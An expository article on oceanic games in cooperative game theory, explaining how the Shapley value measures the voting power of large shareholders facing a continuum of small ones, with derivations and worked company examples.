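# Oceanic games: the value of major players facing a continuum of small ones

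## Coalitions, weighted votes and the Shapley value

An oceanic game is a mathematical model of a vote in which a few voters hold large blocks of votes and a vast number of others each hold a tiny share of the rest. The mathematicians Norman Shapiro, John Milnor and Lloyd Shapley developed it around 1960 in research memoranda for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The model belongs to cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve by acting together and how their members might divide the proceeds.

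The standard example is a public company in which one shareholder has 30% of the votes, several thousand others share the remaining 70%, and a resolution needs more than half of all votes to pass. How much of the control does the large shareholder have?

A shareholder's share of control can differ widely from its share of the votes. A holder of 51% has all the control, and the other 49% of the votes give none. If one shareholder has 30% and the rest are small, the large holder needs support from a little over 20 of the remaining 70 points to win, whereas the small holders need more than 50 of those 70 to win without it. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shareholder Voting Power* (2026), in roughly two-thirds of the US firms whose largest shareholder owns between 25 and 30% of the stock, that shareholder has voting power above 80%, and in nearly a third it is above 99%. Those figures come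 from a measure that political scientists developed, and a different measure can give a very different number. The Shapley value, on which the theory of oceanic games rests, gives a 30% holder with no large rival only about two fifths of the power.

### Worth, weights and quotas

A coalition is any set of players acting together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defined the worth $v(S)$ of a coalition $S$ as the amount it can be sure of winning whatever everybody else does. He also gave two conditions under which one number per coalition is an adequate description. First, outsiders must be able to carry out their worst threats against the coalition with almost no loss to themselves, because otherwise $v(S)$ is too pessimistic. Second, the players must have something like money, which they all measure on the same scale and can transfer freely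 to one another.

Voting is the simplest case. In a weighted majority game, each player $i$ has a weight $w_i$ (a number of votes), and a coalition wins if its total weight is at least the quota $q$. A winning coalition is worth 1 and any other is worth 0. The game is usually written $[q; w_1, \dots, w_n]$, so $[6; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]$ represents a body of eight players with ten votes in total, where passing a motion takes six votes.

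### Random arrival

To find a player's Shapley value, imagine the players entering a room one at a time, in random order, with all orders equally likely. Each arrival may raise the worth of the group in the room, and the newcomer gets the credit for the whole of the rise. The value is the average of that credit over all orders. If $P_i$ is the set of players who arrive before player $i$, then

$$\varphi_i = E\big[\,v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\,\big],$$

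where $E$ stands for the average over all $n!$ orders of $n$ players.

In a weighted majority game the worth of the group in the room starts at 0, jumps to 1 at some point and stays there. Exactly one player causes the jump, and that player is pivotal. So the Shapley value of a voter is just the probability of being pivotal in a random order. This voting form goes by the name of the Shapley–Shubik index, after Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, who applied it to the United States Congress among other bodies. They meant it as an a priori measure: it depends on the rules and the weights, and takes no account of who usually agrees with whom. (The Banzhaf index, its main rival, treats all coalitions instead of all orders as equally likely.)

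Of course shareholders do not vote in random order, one behind the other. The order is a device for averaging, and a sceptic could reasonably ask why anyone should average in this way and not in some other. The usual reply is an axiomatic one. Four conditions, which *Advances in Value Theory* lists as the standard ones, leave room for only one rule:

- Efficiency: the values of all players add up to the worth of the coalition of everybody.
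- Symmetry: players in identical positions get equal values.
- Linearity (in its basic form, additivity): the value of the sum of two games is the sum of their values.
- Null player: a player who never contributes anything gets zero.

Shapley himself used three axioms. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, the first covered both efficiency and the null player. Under this axiom, if only the members of some set $T$ affect what any coalition is worth, then their values add up to $v(T)$. When $T$ contains all the players, this is efficiency. Removing a null player from $T$ does not change the total, so the null player's value must be zero.

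The argument that the axioms single out one rule starts with games in which a coalition is worth some amount $c$ if it contains every member of a particular set $T$, and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ are null and get nothing, so the players in $T$, who are interchangeable, must share $c$ equally. Three of the axioms therefore determine the value of these games. Every game with finitely many players can be written in exactly one way as a sum of such games, allowing negative $c$, so additivity determines its value too. The random-arrival average satisfies all four axioms, so it is the only rule that does.

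That argument relies mostly on additivity, which is also the hardest condition to justify for votes. In the sum of two voting games, some coalition may be worth 2, which is not a possible result of a vote. Shapley and Shubik interpreted additivity as the requirement that, if a committee system consists of two strictly independent parts, evaluating the whole should give the same distribution of power as evaluating the parts separately. This requirement is sensible but less compelling than symmetry, and someone who rejects it can use another index.

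### Three votes against seven single votes

The game $[6; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]$ is a miniature of the company at the start: one player has 30% of the votes and seven others have 10% each. There are $8! = 40{,}320$ orders, but nobody needs to list them. The seven single voters are interchangeable, so all that matters for the large player is how many of them come first. That number can be anything from 0 to 7, and all eight possibilities are equally likely. (Shapley used the same shortcut for a landlord among peasants, putting the landlord in each possible position in turn.)

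If 0, 1 or 2 single voters come before the large player, its three votes bring the total to 3, 4 or 5, still short of the quota. If 3, 4 or 5 come before it, they are too few to win alone, but its votes bring the total to 6, 7 or 8, so the large player is pivotal. If 6 or 7 come before it, they have already won. The large player is pivotal in three of the eight positions, so its value is $3/8$, or 0.375.

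The single voters share the other $5/8$ by efficiency, and each has $5/56$, about 0.089, by symmetry. A direct count gives the same value. A single voter is pivotal when exactly five votes have arrived before it. This happens if five other single voters have arrived and the large player has not, with probability $\tfrac18 \times \tfrac27 = \tfrac{2}{56}$, or if the large player and two other single voters have arrived, with probability $\tfrac18 \times \tfrac37 = \tfrac{3}{56}$.

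The power ratio, a player's value divided by its share of the votes, is useful for comparing players. The large player's ratio is $0.375/0.3 = 1.25$ and a single voter's is about 0.89, so each vote in the large block has about 40% more power than a vote on its own.

That advantage depends on the quota. With any quota from 3 to 8, the large player is pivotal in three of the eight possible positions. With a quota of 9 it is pivotal in two, and with a quota of 10, which requires everyone to agree, in only one. Then all eight players have value $1/8$, and the large player's two extra votes don't increase its value.

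Real companies have far more than seven small shareholders. Suppose each single voter splits into ten people with a tenth of a vote each. The large player is now pivotal when between 30 and 59 of the 70 small voters come first, which is 30 positions out of 71, so the value rises to about 0.423. If each of those voters splits into ten again, the value is 300/701, or about 0.428. The increases are getting smaller, which suggests that the value approaches a limit. Shapiro and Shapley (1978), in *Values of Large Games, I*, proved that when a block of votes in a weighted majority game breaks up among many players, the values of the remaining players always converge as the size of the largest fragment goes to zero, and there is an explicit formula for the limits.

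### A continuum of players

An oceanic game is the limiting case, with a continuum of small players, as many as there are points on a line, instead of 70 or 700. Defining it requires three terms from measure theory, a branch of mathematics.

The continuum of small shareholders can be represented as a line segment with one shareholder at each point. A shareholder's position is only a name, so neighbours on the line need not have anything in common. A measure is a rule that gives every coalition a size, such that the sizes of coalitions with no members in common add up. The natural measure on a segment is length, which here represents the share of the company's votes. If the small shareholders fill a segment of length 0.7, those on a stretch of length 0.2 have 20% of the company's votes between them. A single point has no length, so one small shareholder has zero weight. Even a million of them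 together have zero weight, because only an infinite set of points can have positive length.

An atom is a player who has positive weight alone. HET Website's *The Continuum Economy* points out that the word has its original Greek sense of "indivisible", though newcomers may take it to mean something tiny. A person who occupies a quarter of the line, for example, is an atom because no coalition can contain half of them. In an oceanic game, the atoms are the major players. A game with a continuum of players and no atoms is non-atomic, and a game with both is a mixed game.

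With the total weight set to 1, $[q; w_1, \dots, w_m; \alpha]$ is a game with quota $q$, major players of weights $w_1$ to $w_m$, and an ocean of total weight $\alpha$. The company at the start is $[0.5; 0.3; 0.7]$. The difference between "half" and "more than half" no longer matters, because a single small shareholder's weight is zero. Each major player has a value $\varphi_i$, as before. A single oceanic player has value zero, so we consider the value $\Phi$ of the ocean as a whole. The split companies above show why $\Phi$ can be positive even though each oceanic player's value is zero. Seven single voters together have $5/8$ of the power, and 700 very small ones still have $401/701$, about 0.57.

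The word "ocean" describes the minor players' behaviour as well as their size. Milnor and Shapley (1978), in *Values of Large Games II*, chose it "to suggest the total lack of order or cohesion" among these players. If small shareholders form an association and vote as one, they are no longer an ocean and would have to be modelled as another major player.

No company has infinitely many shareholders, and some economists found the continuum hard to accept in their own field. In 1974, Tjalling Koopmans called models with a continuum of traders "a fanciful extension" of earlier theory. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, defends the continuum on practical grounds, because it is convenient to calculate with and approximates large finite games well. For voting games, the claim about approximation rests on theorems like Shapiro and Shapley's, and the accuracy for a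 given electorate can be calculated.

### Who did what

Interest in large and small shareholders predates oceanic games. In a 1954 footnote, Shapley and Shubik remarked that small holders generally do better against two or more large interests than against one, and that against two large interests of equal size they have more power per share than the large holders do. For example, in the game $[6; 4, 4, 1, 1]$, each large player has 40% of the votes and a value of $1/3$, while each small player has 10% of the votes and a value of $1/6$, so a small player has twice as much power per vote as a large one. Shapley and Shubik thought such a situation must be highly unstable.

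The oceanic model influenced a good deal of research that appeared in print before it did. *Values of mixed games* (Hart, 1973) dates Shapiro and Shapley's memorandum to November 1960 and Milnor and Shapley's, on oceanic games, to February 1961. RAND reissued the second as a paper, *Values of large games, II* (1977), and both works reached a journal only in 1978. The economist Robert Aumann later recalled receiving Milnor and Shapley's article in the post. He remembered it in the summer of 1961, while listening to a talk at Princeton about markets with infinitely many traders, and decided that "the continuum just has to be the right way of doing that". His model of a market with a continuum of traders appeared in 1964.

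A general theory, covering games of any kind and not only votes, followed within a few years. Kannai (1966), in *Values of games with a continuum of players*, defined a value for certain continuum games by treating them as limits of finite ones. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, started from axioms, and their series of memoranda grew into a book, *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974). The book is the standard work on values with a continuum of players, but the oceanic voting model did not originate there. It is mainly about games in which no individual matters. None of its eight chapters is devoted to major players, and an appendix covers finite games.

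Sergiu Hart returned to games with major players. His paper, part of a master's thesis that Aumann supervised, came out a year before the book and built on the memoranda. Hart found that when a game has major players as well as an ocean, the axioms no longer determine a single value. Infinitely many values satisfy them, corresponding to different ways of placing the major players among the small ones. Milnor and Shapley's value is the one that results when each major player is equally likely to arrive at any point during the arrival of the small players.

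## Putting a continuum of voters in random order

In the oceanic game $[q; w_1, \dots, w_m; \alpha]$, write $M = \{1, \dots, m\}$ for the set of major players, and let the interval $I = [0,1]$ represent the ocean, so that a stretch of length $\tfrac12$ is half of the ocean whatever its total weight $\alpha$. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the quota lies between 0 and 1. A coalition consists of a set $S$ of major players and a part $U$ of the ocean. It wins if

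$$w(S) + \alpha\,|U| \ge q,$$

where $w(S)$ is the total weight of $S$ and $|U|$ is the length of $U$. In the company $[0.5; 0.3; 0.7]$, half of the ocean has $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$ of the votes, so it wins together with the large shareholder and loses without.

*Oceanic Games* (Leonardos, Leonardos and Piliouras, 2019), which applies the model to blockchains, lets $U$ be any interval. The general theory allows any measurable set, meaning any set that has a length. The difference doesn't matter here, because the result of a vote depends on $U$ only through its length.

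A player's value in this game should be the probability that the player is pivotal in a random order, as in a finite game. But a random order of a continuum is hard to define.

### Why nobody can shuffle a continuum

A continuum has infinitely many orders, so they cannot all have the same positive probability the way the orders of a finite set can. A uniform random choice can still make sense with infinitely many outcomes. Picking a point uniformly from a line segment, for example, means that sliding a short stretch along the segment does not change the probability that the point lands in it. For orders, the corresponding requirement is that relabelling the players does not change the probabilities.

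A finite number of players can be put in random order by giving each one an independent arrival time, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This method can fail for the ocean, which is a continuum of players, because the set of players who have arrived by time $t$ may not have a length. Without a length, the set has no defined weight, so we can't determine whether it has reached the quota.

Aumann and Shapley therefore admitted only measurable orders. They took up the problem in a RAND memorandum, *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part II*, and then in *The Random Order Approach*, the second chapter of their book. An initial segment of an order consists of all the players who come before a given player $s$. An order is measurable if its initial segments generate exactly the coalitions of the game through complements and countable unions. The ordinary left-to-right order of the line is an example.

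Credit also needs a new definition, because in a smooth game no single small player raises the worth of the group. For a given order, Aumann and Shapley looked for a measure on the players that assigns every initial segment its worth. A coalition's credit is the amount this measure assigns to it. Averaging this credit over all measurable orders would give a value, but the average requires a probability distribution on the set of those orders.

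No way of assigning probabilities to the measurable orders yields a random-order value for the games in a class called pNA. Raut (2018) reports this result, Aumann and Shapley's "Impossibility Principle", in *A Reformulation of Aumann-Shapley Random Order Values of Non-Atomic Games*. The class contains the powers of non-atomic probability measures, their linear combinations, and the limits of those combinations. Roughly, these are the games without major players in which a coalition's worth varies smoothly with its make-up, and they include many economic games.

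To see what goes wrong, suppose an ocean of total weight 1 is divided into two equal halves, $A$ and $B$. Let $a$ and $b$ be the weights of the members of each half who have arrived so far, and let the worth of those who have arrived be $(a-b)^3$. Arriving members of $A$ change the worth at a rate of $3(a-b)^2$, which is never negative. So $A$ earns positive credit in every order except those in which $a = b$ throughout. But the value of $A$ in this game is zero. (In a finite version the halves arrive in nearly equal numbers, and $A$'s average credit vanishes as the number of players grows.) An average of non-negative numbers can be zero only if almost all of them are zero, so $a$ must equal $b$ throughout almost every order.

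The same must hold for every other division into equal halves. A countable collection of divisions approximates all of them, so the exceptional orders still have probability zero in total. But in any order, one of those divisions separates the players who arrive in the first half from those who arrive in the second, and these two groups do not arrive in step. A perfect shuffle is therefore impossible, because it would have to put half of every coalition into the first half of the queue, including the coalition made up of everyone in that first half.

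Games in pNA still have a value despite this result, since Neyman states the theorem that exactly one rule on pNA satisfies the axioms. For finite games, averaging over random orders gives the same number as the axioms, but on pNA only the axioms work. Another negative result of Aumann and Shapley's concerns the axioms themselves. It shows that no rule satisfies them on the much larger class of all games of bounded variation (differences of two games in which a larger coalition is never worth less).

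Voting games lie outside pNA because their worth jumps at the quota, so the impossibility result leaves open whether a special scheme could work for a single voting game. The result does rule out a single shuffle that works for every game with an ocean.

### Three ways round the obstacle

Raut keeps random orders but restricts which ones may occur. A relabelling $\theta$ of the points of the interval puts player $t$ before player $s$ whenever $\theta(t) < \theta(s)$. Orders and relabellings correspond one to one for finite sets but not on a continuum, where sending each $x$ to $x^2$ moves almost every player yet leaves their order unchanged. The set of orders therefore need not form a group, the algebraic structure on which a notion of "equally likely" usually rests. Raut instead puts the probability on a suitable group of relabellings, which induces a probability on the orders. According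 to *Aumann-Shapley random order values of non-atomic games* (1999), the resulting value agrees with the axiomatic one on large parts of pNA. It cannot do so on the whole of pNA, given the argument about the two halves.

Aumann and Shapley's own remedy, which Neyman describes, goes by the name of the mixing value. It starts with a single measurable order and stirs it repeatedly, using relabellings that preserve the size of every coalition. Write $\mu$ for size and $\Theta_k T$ for the place to which the $k$-th relabelling moves coalition $T$. The sequence is mixing if

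$$\mu(S \cap \Theta_k T) \to \mu(S)\,\mu(T)$$

for all coalitions $S$ and $T$, so that in the long run $T$ spreads evenly over everything. If the credit of each coalition approaches a limit, and the limit is the same whatever the starting order and the method of stirring, then that limit is the coalition's mixing value. Every game in pNA has one. The perfect shuffle is then the limit of better and better shuffles, though no order achieves it.

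The oceanic model can use a much simpler construction, because the result of a vote depends only on how many votes the small shareholders present hold in total, not on who they are. The model therefore leaves the order within the ocean unspecified and has exactly a fraction $t$ of the ocean arrive by time $t$. Only the major players arrive at random, at times $X_i$ that are independent and uniformly distributed on $[0,1]$.

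Just before major player $i$ arrives, the weight in the room is

$$W_i = \alpha X_i + \sum_{j:\,X_j < X_i} w_j,$$

and the player's value is the probability of being pivotal,

$$\varphi_i = P\big(W_i < q \le W_i + w_i\big).$$

On a graph, the weight in the room climbs steadily at rate $\alpha$, with a vertical jump of $w_i$ at each time $X_i$. It passes the quota exactly once. If it does so in a jump, the major player who caused the jump is pivotal. Otherwise it passes the quota on a slope, and the pivotal player is somewhere in the ocean. The ocean as a whole therefore has the probability that remains:

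$$\Phi = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \varphi_i .$$

The steady inflow idealises what nearly happens in a large company. Suppose 70,000 equal small shareholders each draw an independent uniform arrival time. The fraction of them present at time $\tfrac12$ then has a standard deviation of about 0.19 percentage points, which the model approximates as zero. The model's values are limits of the values of finite games, and *Values of Large Games, I* established that these limits exist. Giving the major players uniform times is a separate assumption, and Hart showed that other ways of placing them in the ocean give other values. An advantage of uniform times is that they treat a major player's place in the queue like anyone else's.

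### The integral formula

The definition turns into a formula once the arrival time of player $i$ is held fixed. Suppose $i$ arrives at time $p$. Each of the other $m-1$ major players has arrived already with probability $p$ and is still to come with probability $1-p$. So the probability that those already present are exactly the members of some set $S$, with $s$ members, is

$$p^{s}(1-p)^{m-s-1}.$$

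In that case the weight in the room is $w(S) + \alpha p$, and player $i$ is pivotal if

$$w(S) + \alpha p < q \le w(S) + \alpha p + w_i .$$

Solving both inequalities for $p$ gives a window of arrival times:

$$\frac{q - w(S) - w_i}{\alpha} \le p < \frac{q - w(S)}{\alpha}.$$

Part of this window may fall outside the interval from 0 to 1, where no one arrives, and that part has to go. Write $\langle x \rangle$ for $x$ cut off at 0 and 1, so that anything negative becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. Averaging over $p$ and adding up the possible sets $S$ gives

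$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{i\}} \int_{\langle (q - w(S) - w_i)/\alpha \rangle}^{\langle (q - w(S))/\alpha \rangle} p^{s}(1-p)^{m-s-1}\,dp .$$

This is Shapiro and Shapley's formula. *The Pricing of Shares with Different Voting Power* (Rydqvist, 1987) starts from it to study Swedish companies. The formula has one integral for every set of other major players, so there are $2^{m-1}$ integrals, which means two for a company with two large shareholders and 32 for one with six. Each integrand is a polynomial, so a computer can evaluate the integrals easily.

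One of Rydqvist's examples has two large shareholders, with 30% and 10% of the votes: $[0.5; 0.3, 0.1; 0.6]$. For the 30% holder, $S$ is either empty or contains the 10% holder. If it is empty, the window runs from $0.2/0.6 = \tfrac13$ to $0.5/0.6 = \tfrac56$. If the 10% holder has already arrived, the window comes earlier, from $\tfrac16$ to $\tfrac23$. Therefore

$$\varphi_1 = \int_{1/3}^{5/6} (1-p)\,dp + \int_{1/6}^{2/3} p\,dp = \tfrac{15}{72} + \tfrac{15}{72} = \tfrac{5}{12} \approx 0.417 .$$

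The same calculation for the 10% holder gives $\tfrac{3}{72} + \tfrac{3}{72} = \tfrac{1}{12}$, or about 0.083, and the ocean has the remaining half.

### One major player

With a single major player of weight $w$, the only possible $S$ is the empty set and the polynomial under the integral is 1. The value is just the length of the window. If neither end needs cutting off,

$$\varphi = \frac{q}{\alpha} - \frac{q-w}{\alpha} = \frac{w}{\alpha} = \frac{w}{1-w}.$$

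At a quota of one half this holds for every $w$ below one half. A holder of 30% of the votes has a value of $0.3/0.7$, or about 0.429, which the split companies were approaching, and the ocean has the other 0.571. A 5% holder has a value of 0.053, barely more than its share of the votes. A holder of 25% has one third of the power, a holder of one third has half, and a holder of 40% has two thirds. The value approaches 1 as $w$ approaches one half, so it does not jump when a large shareholder acquires an outright majority.

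The major player's value, $w/(1-w)$, does not depend on the quota as long as $w \le q \le 1-w$. Under this condition, the major player does not exceed the quota alone, the ocean can reach it alone, and the whole window in which the major player is pivotal fits inside the interval. Such a game is called an interior game. A 30% holder has a value of 0.429 at any quota from 0.3 to 0.7, so a company that raised the requirement for a resolution from one half to two thirds of the votes would not change the distribution of power by this measure. Raising the quota makes the window start later but does not shorten it until the window reaches the end of the interval.

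When the quota $q$ is above 0.7, the holder's value is $(1-q)/0.7$, which falls as the quota rises. At a quota of 0.9 it is 0.143, less than half of the holder's share of the votes. At unanimity all players are equal, as they were in the finite company with seven single voters, but here the holder's value is zero because the others form a continuum.

### The average over all quotas

A large shareholder thus has more power than its votes would suggest at some quotas and less at others. Rydqvist cites a theorem of Milnor and Shapley's according to which the two balance exactly: a major player's value, averaged over all quotas from 0 to 1, equals its weight. The proof takes one line. With the arrival times fixed, player $i$ is pivotal for precisely those quotas that lie between $W_i$ and $W_i + w_i$, an interval of length $w_i$, so

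$$\int_0^1 \varphi_i(q)\,dq = E\left[\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{W_i < q \le W_i + w_i\}\,dq\right] = E[w_i] = w_i ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. By subtraction, the average value of the ocean is $\alpha$. Nothing in the line depends on the arrival times being uniform or independent, so the theorem says rather little about which way of ordering the players is the right one.

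One can check this for the 30% holder by graphing the value against the quota. The value rises in a straight line from 0 at a quota of 0 to $\tfrac37$ at a quota of 0.3, stays there until 0.7, and falls in a straight line to 0 at a quota of 1. The area under the graph is $\tfrac37 \times 0.7 = 0.3$.

A major player is exactly as weak at a quota of 0.1 as at 0.9, because reversing an order of arrival makes the player who was pivotal for quota $q$ pivotal for quota $1-q$, and the reversed order is just as likely. Rydqvist wrote that an excess of power at small quotas has to make up for the weakness of major players near unanimity, but that can't be right for very small quotas. The excess comes at middle quotas, between about 0.21 and 0.79 for a 30% holder. Most real quotas are in that range, which is why large shareholders with no large rival so often have more power than their share of the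 votes.

### Voters who share one unknown probability

The integral formula can also be interpreted without an order of arrival. Suppose $p$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and every voter then supports a proposal with probability $p$, independently of the others. A fraction $p$ of the ocean votes in favour, because in a continuum the chance variations cancel out. The probability that the other major players in favour are exactly those in $S$ is $p^s(1-p)^{m-s-1}$, as before. Player $i$ is decisive if the proposal fails without $i$ and passes with $i$. This condition gives the same pair of inequalities, so the probability that $i$ is decisive is $\varphi_i$.

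In the company with one large shareholder, that shareholder decides the vote whenever between $\tfrac27$ and $\tfrac57$ of the small holders (about 29% to 71%) are in favour. The probability of this is $\tfrac37$, or about 0.429.

This reading shows that the Shapley–Shubik approach implicitly assumes correlated voting, as Ruff and Pukelsheim (2009) point out in *A Stochastic Synopsis of Binary Voting Rules*. When $p$ is unknown, one person's vote in favour is evidence that $p$ is high, and therefore that others are in favour too. Any two voters vote the same way with probability $\tfrac23$, compared with $\tfrac12$ if each tossed a fair coin independently.

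Election results give this some support. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the coin-tossing model on data from US and European elections and rejected it. The model implies that the probability of one vote deciding an election with $n$ voters is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, but they found it to be roughly proportional to $1/n$. A common unknown $p$ with a uniform distribution gives $1/n$ for equal voters, but so does almost any other smooth distribution of $p$ that does not change with $n$. The uniform distribution is also an odd description of real votes, since it makes 95% support as likely as a near tie. The choice of distribution matters a good deal, because if support among small shareholders always fell between 30 and 70%, the 30% holder would decide every vote.

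### How much rests on the lack of order and cohesion

*Values of Large Games II* assumes that the ocean has no organisation, but real small voters have parties, associations, and common interests, and they sometimes don't vote. We can use the formulas to calculate how much each of these factors would change the 30% holder's value of 0.429.

The 30% holder loses power when small shareholders form an association. If small shareholders with 20% of the votes agree to vote as one, the game becomes $[0.5; 0.3, 0.2; 0.5]$ and the 30% holder's value falls to 0.36. If the association grows to 40% of the votes, the value falls to 0.111. If every small shareholder joins, no ocean remains, the association has 70% of the votes and the large shareholder has no power. Leonardos and colleagues observe that an ocean with more than half of the votes is still not "in control", because it has no structure for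 exercising control. The ocean's 0.571 in this company is the probability that one of its members is pivotal, rather than a power that anyone holds.

Abstention has the opposite effect. Suppose only a fraction $\tau$ of the ocean votes, and a resolution needs half of the votes cast. The large shareholder's value becomes $w/(\tau\alpha)$ as long as this is below 1. If 70% of small shareholders vote, the 30% holder's value is 0.612. If 43% or fewer vote, the 30% holder has a majority of the votes cast and its value is 1. Small shareholders are likely to stay away, as Rydqvist says, because attending a meeting takes time and information, and each has almost no chance of affecting the result.

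Rydqvist still defends the model, using a hypothesis Henry Manne proposed in 1964. If the large shareholders run the company in a way most shareholders consider bad, its share price falls, and an outsider can buy up votes from the ocean and take over. Small shareholders then exert their influence through the threat of selling, and the values describe votes that never take place. The argument depends on real competition for control of companies. Under it, a value of 0.429 would indicate what a position is worth in a possible future struggle, rather than how often the large shareholder gets its way at meetings.

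Shared interests are harder to deal with because they can raise or lower the number. Rydqvist traces the problem to the symmetry axiom, under which only a player's weight may affect its value. This excludes promises, threats and personal loyalty between shareholders, even though members of one family, for instance, usually vote together. He thought the axiom was a major reason the model might fail on real data.

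The second interpretation of the formula shows roughly how large the effect is. If the ocean consists of two equal camps, each with its own unknown $p$, independent of the other's, then support in the ocean as a whole is the average of two uniform numbers. This average tends to be closer to one half than a single uniform number, and the 30% holder decides the vote with probability $33/49$, about 0.67. If the camps are opposed, so that one supports a proposal with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, support in the ocean is always one half and the large shareholder decides every time. (These are probabilities of being decisive and no longer Shapley values.) The small shareholders form no blocks and make no agreements in either case, as the model requires, but the result still moves from 0.43 to 0.67 or to 1, depending on how their opinions are correlated.

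## How much power each major player has

When a company has only one large shareholder, with weight $w$, that shareholder's value at a quota of one half is $w/(1-w)$, which depends only on its own weight. When there are two, the value of each depends on both weights and can fall well below its share of the votes.

The game with two major players is $[0.5; w_1, w_2; \alpha]$, where $\alpha = 1 - w_1 - w_2$. Two numbers describe it completely, so every possible case fits on a flat map with $w_1$ on one axis and $w_2$ on the other. Rydqvist reproduces such a map from Milnor and Shapley's memorandum. It is a triangle, because the two weights cannot add up to more than 1, and the lines $w_1 = \tfrac12$, $w_2 = \tfrac12$ and $w_1 + w_2 = \tfrac12$ cut it into four smaller triangles of equal size:

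- Interior game: the two major players together have at most half of the votes, so the ocean has at least half.
- Balance of power: neither major player has half of the votes, and nor does the ocean.
- Majority control by player 1: $w_1$ is above one half, so player 1 has value 1 and everyone else has 0.
- Majority control by player 2: the same with the roles exchanged.

Under majority control, each major player's power can be found without calculation. The interior game and the balance of power have different formulas because the ocean can win without the major players only in the interior game.

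### When the ocean has a majority

Player 1 is pivotal if the total weight $W$ of the players who arrive before it lies between $q - w_1$ and $q$, a range of length $w_1$. To find its value, we need to know how likely each $W$ is.

The weight in the room can reach $W$ with or without player 2. If player 2 is absent, the whole of $W$ comes from the ocean, so the time is $W/\alpha$, and the probability that player 2 is still absent at that time is $1 - W/\alpha$. If player 2 is present, the ocean has supplied only $W - w_2$, so the time is $(W-w_2)/\alpha$, and this is also the probability that player 2 has arrived by then. Between jumps the weight grows at rate $\alpha$, so a uniform arrival time for player 1 means a density of $1/\alpha$ per unit of weight. The probability density of $W$ is therefore

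$$\frac1\alpha\left[\left(1 - \frac{W}{\alpha}\right) + \frac{W - w_2}{\alpha}\right] = \frac1\alpha\left(1 - \frac{w_2}{\alpha}\right).$$

$W$ has cancelled out. Multiplying the density by the length of the range gives the value:

$$\varphi_1 = \frac{w_1}{\alpha}\left(1 - \frac{w_2}{\alpha}\right) = \frac{w_1(\alpha - w_2)}{\alpha^2}.$$

The calculation is correct as long as the whole range lies between $w_2$ and $\alpha$, where both ways of reaching $W$ are possible. This holds exactly when $w_1 + w_2 \le q \le \alpha$, which is the definition of an interior game.

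Every weight in the room between $w_2$ and $\alpha$ is equally likely, so changing the quota does not change player 1's value as long as player 1's range stays between those limits. In the company with holders of 30% and 10%, for example, the 30% holder's value is 0.417 at any quota from 40 to 60%. At a quota of 50%, the 30% holder is pivotal with probability 0.208 with the 10% holder in the room and 0.208 without. At 40%, these probabilities are 0.125 and 0.292, which also add up to 0.417.

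In the formula, $w_1/\alpha$ is the value player 1 would have if it faced the same ocean with no rival, and the rival reduces that value by a fraction $w_2/\alpha$. In the 30/10/60 company, the 30% holder starts from $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$ and loses a sixth of it, which leaves 0.417, matching the integral formula. The 10% holder starts from 0.167 and loses half, which leaves 0.083. The ocean has the remaining 0.50.

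The power ratios are 1.39 for the 30% holder and 0.83 each for the 10% holder and the ocean. People often describe a 30% stake as "working control", but Rydqvist found its ratio strikingly low, since a shareholder with exactly half the votes has a ratio of 2. He reasoned that a 30% holder who departs far from what most shareholders think profitable will lose the vote.

The 10% holder's ratio, which he described as hardly distinguishable from the ocean's, is exactly equal to it in this example because the 30% holder has half as many votes as the ocean. It follows from the interior formula that the smaller major player has more power per vote than the ocean if $w_1 < \alpha/2$, and less if $w_1 > \alpha/2$. The larger major player's ratio is never below the ocean's.

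Leonardos and colleagues include a more extreme example, a 40/9/51 split. The 40% holder has a value of $0.4 \times 0.42 / 0.51^2 = 0.646$, the 9% holder has 0.038 and the ocean has 0.316. The ratios of value to vote share are 1.61, 0.42 and 0.62. A vote in the 9% block therefore has about two thirds of the power of a vote in the ocean and about a quarter of the power of a vote in the 40% block.

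If neither major player has more than 25% of the votes, the differences between power and vote share are small. The ocean's power ratio is between 0.89 and 1, and at 25/25/50 all three ratios are exactly 1. Errors in the weights hardly matter in this range, which helped Rydqvist, who had to work with imperfect shareholder data. They matter much more once a holder with only small rivals passes about 35% and the ocean's ratio begins to fall quickly.

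### When nobody has a majority

In the balance-of-power region, the two major players can win together without the ocean, and the ocean can't win alone. All that either of them needs, if the other one is absent, is enough oceanic votes to reach one half. Let $a_1$ be the fraction of the ocean that player 1 needs in that case, and $a_2$ the fraction that player 2 needs:

$$a_1 = \frac{\tfrac12 - w_1}{\alpha}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{\tfrac12 - w_2}{\alpha}.$$

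These fractions add up to exactly 1, since $(\tfrac12 - w_1) + (\tfrac12 - w_2) = \alpha$.

If player 2 is not in the room, player 1 is pivotal on arriving after time $a_1$, when enough of the ocean is there. Both major players must then arrive in the last stretch of time, which has length $1 - a_1 = a_2$, and player 1 must come first. The probability of this is $\tfrac12 a_2^2$. If player 2 is already in the room, player 1 is pivotal on arriving before time $a_2$, because after that player 2 and the ocean have already won. Now both must arrive in the opening stretch of length $a_2$, and player 1 must come last, which again has probability $\tfrac12 a_2^2$. Adding the two gives

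$$\varphi_1 = a_2^2 = \left(\frac{1 - 2w_2}{2\alpha}\right)^2.$$

By the same argument, $\varphi_2 = a_1^2$, and the ocean's value is $\Phi = 1 - a_1^2 - a_2^2 = 2a_1a_2$. A major player's value is therefore the square of the fraction of the ocean that its *rival* needs, and its own weight affects this value only through $\alpha$.

Take the 35/20/45 split. The 35% holder needs 15 of the ocean's 45 points, which is a third, and the 20% holder needs 30 of them, which is two thirds. The values are $4/9$ for the larger holder, $1/9$ for the smaller and $4/9$ for the ocean. At 40/30/30 the larger holder needs 10 of 30 points and the smaller needs 20, again a third and two thirds, so the values are the same, although the smaller holder has half as many votes again as before. (Leonardos and colleagues list both splits, with identical values.)

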